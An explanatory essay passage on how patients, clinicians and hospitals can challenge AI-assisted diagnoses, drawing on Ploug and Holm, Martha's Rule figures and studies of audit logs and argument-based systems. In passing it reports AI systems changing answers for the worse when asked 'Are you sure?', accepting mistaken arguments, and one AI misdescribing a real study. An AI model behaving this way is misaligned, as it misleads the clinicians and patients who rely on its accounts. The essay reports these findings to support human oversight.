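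| Division of labour | 11. What part did AI play?<br>12. What part did health professionals play?<br>13. Who is responsible for the decision? |

Questions 8 to 10 are on the list because an accuracy figure gives a patient little basis for a challenge. Ploug and Holm say it makes little sense to contest a diagnosis merely because the system performs poorly, since poor performance does not identify anything the system should have considered. They also think a patient who can make an initial case for bias should be able to have her own diagnosis investigated for it. Staff could change one input, such as her recorded ethnicity, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

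They do not want hospitals to give every patient thirteen answers, because they expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. The only duty that applies in every case is to tell the patient that a professional used AI advice. Developers and hospitals must have the other answers ready, and hospitals must train staff to help patients work out whether an objection is sound.

This differs from contestability by design, in which developers build the means of challenging a system into the system. Ploug and Holm describe principles that Hirsch and colleagues proposed in 2017, under which developers release the system in phases, improve it with feedback from expert users, let those users trace an output to its sources, and record their disagreements with it. These features help clinicians who use the software every day, but they do not settle what a hospital owes a patient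 who has just received a diagnosis.

### Does this require an explainable system?

Some researchers call a system explainable only if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No deep learning system could meet that standard, so a hospital that insisted on it would have to give up some of the most accurate software. Ploug and Holm argue that answering their thirteen questions would not require less accurate software, because the questions mostly concern how developers built and tested the system and how the hospital uses it. The costs they acknowledge are for collecting the information and training staff to explain it.

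The argument holds for most of the list, but question 8 is harder to answer. If a risk score uses only age, breast density and family history, the hospital may be able to say which of them raised a woman's score. But when a neural network reads an image, staff have to rely on an explanation method that approximates what the network did. Question 9 is also harder, because it requires a system that gives probabilities for several diagnoses rather than a single suspicion score.

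Five years later, Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, were sceptical about such explanation methods. They argue that the method simplifies the model and the doctor then simplifies the explanation, so what the patient hears is two steps removed from what the model did. They also say that most methods show which features matter to a system in general, not why it reached a particular patient's result. That is overstated, since a heat map applies to one image, and LIME, which they consider probably the most used method, approximates the model around a single case.

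Their stronger point is that patients often have questions that no account of the model's inner workings would answer. A woman who expected a different diagnosis wants to know why the doctor ruled it out, but many systems never explicitly compare the two diagnoses. She may also ask who developed the software, whether they had a conflict of interest, or why her doctor followed its advice.

An explanation can still expose a mistake. In one of their examples, a patient learns that a test result matters to the system's diagnosis, but she knows she never had the test. She can see that something has gone wrong without understanding the model or the disease.

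### A second opinion, possibly from another machine

A patient who doubts a diagnosis could refuse AI involvement, but she would then lose its benefits. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that a right to a second opinion protects her better. They mean a positive right, so the health service would have to arrange the opinion, not just allow her to seek one.

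One of their reasons applies only to AI. A doctor who looks again may notice her own mistake, but rerunning a locked model, which has stopped learning, is not a review because the same data always produce the same output. Chatbots can change their answers, but the "Are you sure?" experiments showed that the new answer may be worse.

Ploug and Holm think another AI system could give the second opinion if it is independent. It would cost less than a doctor's time and could respond in an emergency. They also expect doctors whose judgement AI has not influenced to become harder to find. But they leave open what makes one system independent of another, and the value of the second opinion depends heavily on that.

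Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The second reviews 100 of the first one's outputs, 10 of which are wrong. If their errors are independent, it will contradict 9 of the wrong outputs and 9 of the correct ones. When the two agree, the output is about 99% likely to be right. When they disagree, it is 50% likely to be right and needs a doctor's attention. If the second system repeats 8 of the 10 errors, it will contradict only 2 wrong outputs and 2 correct ones, and an output they agree on is 92% likely to be right, barely better than the first system's 90% alone. Buying the second system from a different company does not guarantee independence. To test for it, the hospital has to run both systems on cases with known outcomes and count how often they are wrong about the same patients.

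An AI reviewer may also apply a different standard from the one doctors use. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge decisions that other AI systems made as 300 cases unfolded step by step. It rated 50% of the decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the clinicians' standard. A patient who relied on that model would get many warnings that doctors would consider unfounded. But the clinicians' standard was also uncertain. When ten clinicians rated the same 50 errors, they agreed on which were potentially harmful only slightly more than expected by chance.

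In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues included the second opinion in a broader set of patient rights, summarised in the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*. Patients could ask for an explanation or a second opinion, and give or withdraw consent to the use of AI. They could also refuse a diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data about them if they had not agreed to it. Ploug and his colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act regulates systems by risk and so overlooks patients' differing preferences, the long-term effects of AI on health care, and patients' lack of a voice in regulation.

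None of these four rights obliges anyone to reconsider the original decision, even if a second opinion contradicts it.

### Who can use the information?

Information does not help a patient who cannot interpret it. *The Duty to Care*, an article previewed by Bar-Ilan University, argues more broadly that AI regulation assumes an autonomous person who receives notices and exercises rights, when patients are often anxious, confused, impaired or dependent on a professional's judgement. Yu adds that the patients who could benefit most from such rights are the least able to use them.

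This is a good objection to giving a patient thirteen answers and leaving her to build a case. But she can use some of the answers much more easily than others.

| Who can use it | Information | A challenge it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The patient alone | Types and sources of data; the roles of AI and staff; who is responsible; what would reopen the decision | "You don't have my earlier biopsy on file." |
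| A clinician | Performance; the most important inputs; alternative diagnoses | "Scarring from the biopsy could explain these specks." |
| An auditor | Training data; who labelled them; tests for bias; how testers measured performance | "The tests included almost no women who had had a biopsy." |

The wording of an item can change which row it belongs in. A patient can act on "tell us if you notice a lump or a change in your nipple", but not on a list of radiological findings that would reopen the decision. She cannot assess a training dataset, but she can use a plain statement of which patients the developers tested the software on.

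Other problems, such as bias, show up only in an audit of many cases. Ploug and Holm cite a study of a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving that care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The six items that a patient can use alone help her find a wrong fact or a missing step, but they do not show whether the medical judgement was right. She also needs a clinician who can assess her objection and an institution that can detect errors across many patients.

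### What the patient needs

Patients first need notice that AI is involved. Yu thinks hospitals should tell them where AI is used in their care, which decisions it can influence and which remain under human control. A useful notice, which could fit on one page, would also list the data the system used, give the grounds for reopening the decision and name someone to contact.

She also needs a way to correct the data, and the correction must lead to a review of the decision. If the system can use the missing fact, staff can enter it and run the system again. If the software analyses only the current image, a clinician has to take account of an old biopsy.

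Finally, she needs access to an independent reviewer with the power to change the outcome. The best evidence that this can work in hospitals comes from Martha's Rule, an English scheme that does not involve AI. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's concerns. Patients, families and staff can ask for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls over 19 months, 72% of them from families and carers.

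People who use the scheme are often disagreeing with a formula. Hospitals combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score, and staff escalate a patient's care if the score is high enough. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls that turned out to concern acute deterioration. In 81% of these cases, the score would not have triggered escalation, but in 69% of those, the patient then had a change in treatment or a transfer. The callers did not need to understand the formula to get a useful review.

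These figures do not show how often callers were right, because they leave out calls in which reviewers found no acute deterioration. Reviewers found acute deterioration in 32% of all calls (60% of calls from staff, 29% from families and 20% from patients). NHS England's data also have no comparison group, so they cannot show how many patients would have received the same care without a call. The callers were asking for more attention, so a mistaken call leads to an unnecessary review, whereas a mistaken objection to a cancer flag could leave a tumour untreated.

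People also cannot turn to a reviewer they do not know exists. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that 32% of 2,047 people surveyed had heard of Martha's Rule, and that those with a higher education were four times as likely to have heard of it. An evaluation at three hospital sites found that callers needed to hear more about what staff had done in response.

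The scheme's partial remedy is to ask patients every day whether they feel better or worse. Of the calls about acute deterioration that this question prompted, 80% led to changed care. A screening clinic could similarly ask every woman about earlier procedures and changes in her breasts before anyone reads her scan. If staff had asked, the woman whose nipple had turned inward would not have needed to contest her all-clear to get that fact considered.

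### What the clinician needs

A clinician should record her judgement before seeing the AI's. The record gives the hospital evidence of whether she forms her own opinion and how often she abandons it. It would also help a patient who wants to know what her radiologist thought before the alert appeared, and a radiologist who has to defend disagreeing with the AI in court. However, the experiments on the order of advice suggested that a hospital may lose some of the benefit of good advice by delaying it.

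She also needs to know the system's validated limits, meaning the patients, equipment and tasks for which testers have shown that it works. This information is most useful as an on-screen warning when a patient falls outside those limits.

She needs enough time to use both. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical documentation. Lack of time may not have been the cause, but a clinician with only seconds per case has little chance of stopping such recommendations.

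Finally, the hospital should not punish clinicians merely for overriding the AI, the way naviHealth allegedly punished staff who missed its target for predicted lengths of stay.

The clinician should also give reasons for an override, especially when the AI system keeps making decisions about the same patient. Chen and colleagues took 150 sequences of decisions in which an AI had made a serious error, and had the same system continue after different kinds of feedback. When the feedback was only that the decision had been rejected and should be reconsidered, which is all a "reject" button would convey, the error was gone at the next step in 24.8% of cases, compared with 73.6% when the feedback stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

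However, a new and potentially unsafe problem appeared within the next two steps in 30.2% of the cases with detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of those with a bare rejection. Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems kept applying a correction after new test results had made it out of date. A clinician who corrects such a system should therefore check its next few decisions. The researchers screened their corrections carefully, so the experiment does not show what happens when the clinician is wrong. The experiments in which models accepted mistaken arguments suggest that this could be a serious problem.

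### Records and arguments that a reviewer can examine

A reviewer needs a record of what the system and the staff did. A basic log would contain the software version, the system's input and output, the clinician's first judgement, the final decision and the reason for any override.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, a system that works through an emergency case by choosing from lists of tests and diagnoses. At each step it logs the information it had and the probability it gave to every option. A typical run takes about two seconds, so a reviewer can remove one test result, run the case again and see whether the diagnosis changes.

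One patient in their study had recently had her gallbladder removed. From her history alone, the system estimated an 89% probability of an inflamed gallbladder and a 5% probability of a pulmonary embolism. After a chest scan, it raised the probability of an embolism to 96%, and that diagnosis was correct. Someone without medical training could have read the first entry in the log and objected that the patient had no gallbladder.

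Bao and colleagues tested the system on 546 past emergency admissions. It made 71 errors, 67 of them among the 277 cases in which it was less confident. The other 210 diagnoses in that group were correct, so a clinician reviewing the group would still have to pick out the errors. In each of the remaining four errors, the system became confident after a single imaging report. Without those reports, it would have diagnosed three of the four cases correctly.

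Rerunning a case shows what an output depended on, but not whether the evidence was faulty. In one of the four cases, the scan report described bleeding after gallbladder surgery, and the system diagnosed the bleeding. The hospital's recorded diagnosis was the inflammation that led to the operation, but the scan report may still have been accurate. Bao and colleagues want prospective trials, which could also test whether clinicians with such a log catch more errors than those without one.

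Another approach lets users challenge the reasoning directly. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model write out the arguments for and against a recommendation, each with a link to its source. A separate program then applies fixed rules to decide which arguments to accept. If the system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a disease it treats, a physician can add that the drug would be dangerous for this patient. The program then recalculates and may recommend something else.

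This design has an advantage over a chatbot because a program with fixed rules should not change its recommendation just because a user sounds confident or repeats an objection. If someone checks the links, they could also help people like Joe Riley, whose AI misdescribed a real study. But the rules determine how arguments affect each other, not whether they are true. If the physician confuses two patients and enters the wrong allergy, the recommendation may change as easily as it would for the right one. Vasileiou and colleagues present a vision rather than a trial, and they say researchers still need to find out whether inspecting the arguments saves time or reduces errors, and how easily people can find and correct mistakes.

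### What the institution needs

A hospital can use its logs to calculate error rates for different groups of patients only if it knows which outputs were wrong. To find out, it has to follow up cases in which clinicians accepted the AI's output as well as cases in which they overrode it. If it checks only the overrides, it will miss the errors that clinicians accepted.

Rereading a few old scans is not enough to tell whether screening is missing cancers. In the earlier screening example, about one in 600 women with an all-clear had a missed cancer. A random sample of 200 all-clears would contain no missed cancers about 72% of the time, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that screening was missing none. It would learn more by matching all its screening results against a cancer registry a year or two later. This could also show how many rejected alerts had pointed to real tumours, which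 the German screening study could not establish.

Challenges can reveal a problem sooner. Suppose about 10% of challenges to mammogram flags normally succeed, but over a year, 20 women with earlier biopsies contest a flag and 9 succeed. At the usual rate, the hospital would expect 2 successes, and 9 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

That does not prove that the software is worse for women with earlier biopsies, for the same reason that an overturn rate is not an error rate. These women may have better evidence to offer. The hospital should examine the flags that other women with earlier biopsies did not contest. If the false-alarm rate is unacceptably high among those flags too, the hospital can have two radiologists read the scans of all women with earlier biopsies without the software, and keep using it for everyone else.

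### What researchers have tested

Some of these requirements are already in use, some are supported by experiments on one part of the problem, and others are mainly proposals.

| Requirement | Evidence or status |
|---|---|
| Notice | Proposed by ethicists; the law already requires it for some automated decisions |
| Correction of data | An existing legal right in Europe and the US, but without a right to a new reading |
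| Independent reviewer | In use for insurance appeals and Martha's Rule; the figures show changed decisions, not better health |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's | Tested in experiments: less deference and less blame from mock jurors, but mixed effects on accuracy |
| Validated limits | Recommended by US regulators; the sepsis study shows how an overall result can mislead |
| Enough time | Supported mainly by argument and by data on how quickly radiologists read |
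| Protected overrides | Proposed by the American Medical Association; Chen and colleagues tested the value of giving reasons, on replayed cases |
| Logs that allow a new run | Tested on past admissions by Bao and colleagues |
| Error rates by group | Audits have found serious bias |
| Follow-up of accepted and overridden cases | Screening programmes already track missed cancers; the German study did not follow up every rejected alert |
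| Suspension after a pattern of challenges | A proposal |
| Arguments that users can attack | A proposal, with early prototypes |

### One challenge from notice to outcome

Suppose the 58-year-old woman with the specks goes to a hospital that meets the requirements for patients, clinicians and institutions. The intake form has a question about earlier breast procedures, but she leaves it blank because her biopsy was at another hospital and found nothing. Her radiologist reads the mammogram and records that it looks normal. The software shows its alert only after that, with an estimated 5% probability of cancer. The radiologist looks again, orders further images and remains unsure. She recommends a biopsy and records why she changed her mind.

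Two days later, the woman receives a one-page notice. It says that the software marked an area the radiologist had first considered normal, and that the radiologist now recommends a biopsy. It also says that the software used only the current images and that the hospital has no record of earlier procedures. It adds that earlier images or biopsy results could change the recommendation, and gives a number to call.

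The patient calls and explains that she had a biopsy in the same place four years ago. The hospital takes a week to obtain the old images and the laboratory report. The software cannot use either, so running it again would not help. A second radiologist compares the old and new images without knowing what the software or her colleague concluded. She finds the specks beside the small metal clip that marks the biopsy site, and their number and shape have not changed. She estimates the probability of cancer at about 1%.

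The second radiologist then reads the earlier opinions, including the software's, and finds nothing that changes her view. She has the authority to withdraw the recommendation, but first she asks how the woman feels about the remaining risk. At a 1% risk, even a woman who considers a missed cancer 49 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy would have reason to wait. The woman chooses another mammogram in six months, and the hospital sends her the decision and the reasons for it.

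The old images could instead have shown that the specks were new. The second radiologist might then have put the probability at 15% and recommended the biopsy more strongly. The woman's challenge would not have changed the recommendation, but the decision would still have been better informed.

In either case, the hospital logs the challenge and its result. It checks the next mammogram and later the cancer registry, because a reversal that looked sensible may prove wrong.

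### Delay, staff time and wrong reversals

The woman's challenge delayed her decision by more than a week. A delay that long is usually acceptable in screening, but Dr. Parker's embolism patient could not wait for another hospital to send its records. Yu accepts that emergencies need exceptions and that unconscious or confused patients may need someone else to act for them. In an emergency, the clinician can override the system, and the hospital can inform the patient and review the case afterwards. The review would come too late to change that patient's treatment, but it could reveal a fault in the system.

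Reviews might take less staff time than the everyday safeguards. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, with the same results as in the earlier example, and one in ten of the 2,130 flagged women contests the flag. If each review takes half an hour, the 213 reviews will take about 107 hours. Giving radiologists an extra 30 seconds for every mammogram would take 833 hours. A hospital could reduce this total by reserving the extra time for women who report a symptom or whose first reading differs from the software's.

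The number of challenges is hard to predict. English hospitals have about 1.5 million admissions a month and received 1,180 Martha's Rule calls in March 2026, so the calls have not overwhelmed the health service as a whole. But not every ward had introduced the scheme, and two-thirds of the public had not heard of it. Further research will examine the scheme's demands on staff and resources.

Reviewers will also reverse some correct outputs. If women with and without cancer are equally likely to contest a flag, about 64 of the 213 who do so have cancer. Suppose each flag would lead to a biopsy, and the reviewers withdraw 60% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct flags. They would spare 89 women an unneeded biopsy and leave about three cancers undiagnosed for the time being, or one for every 28 biopsies avoided. A woman would accept that exchange if she considers a missed cancer 9 times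 as bad as an unneeded biopsy, but not if she considers it 49 times as bad.

In line with the override model, a hospital can agree to recheck an all-clear on fairly weak evidence, such as a change the woman has noticed herself, but require stronger evidence before it withdraws a flag.
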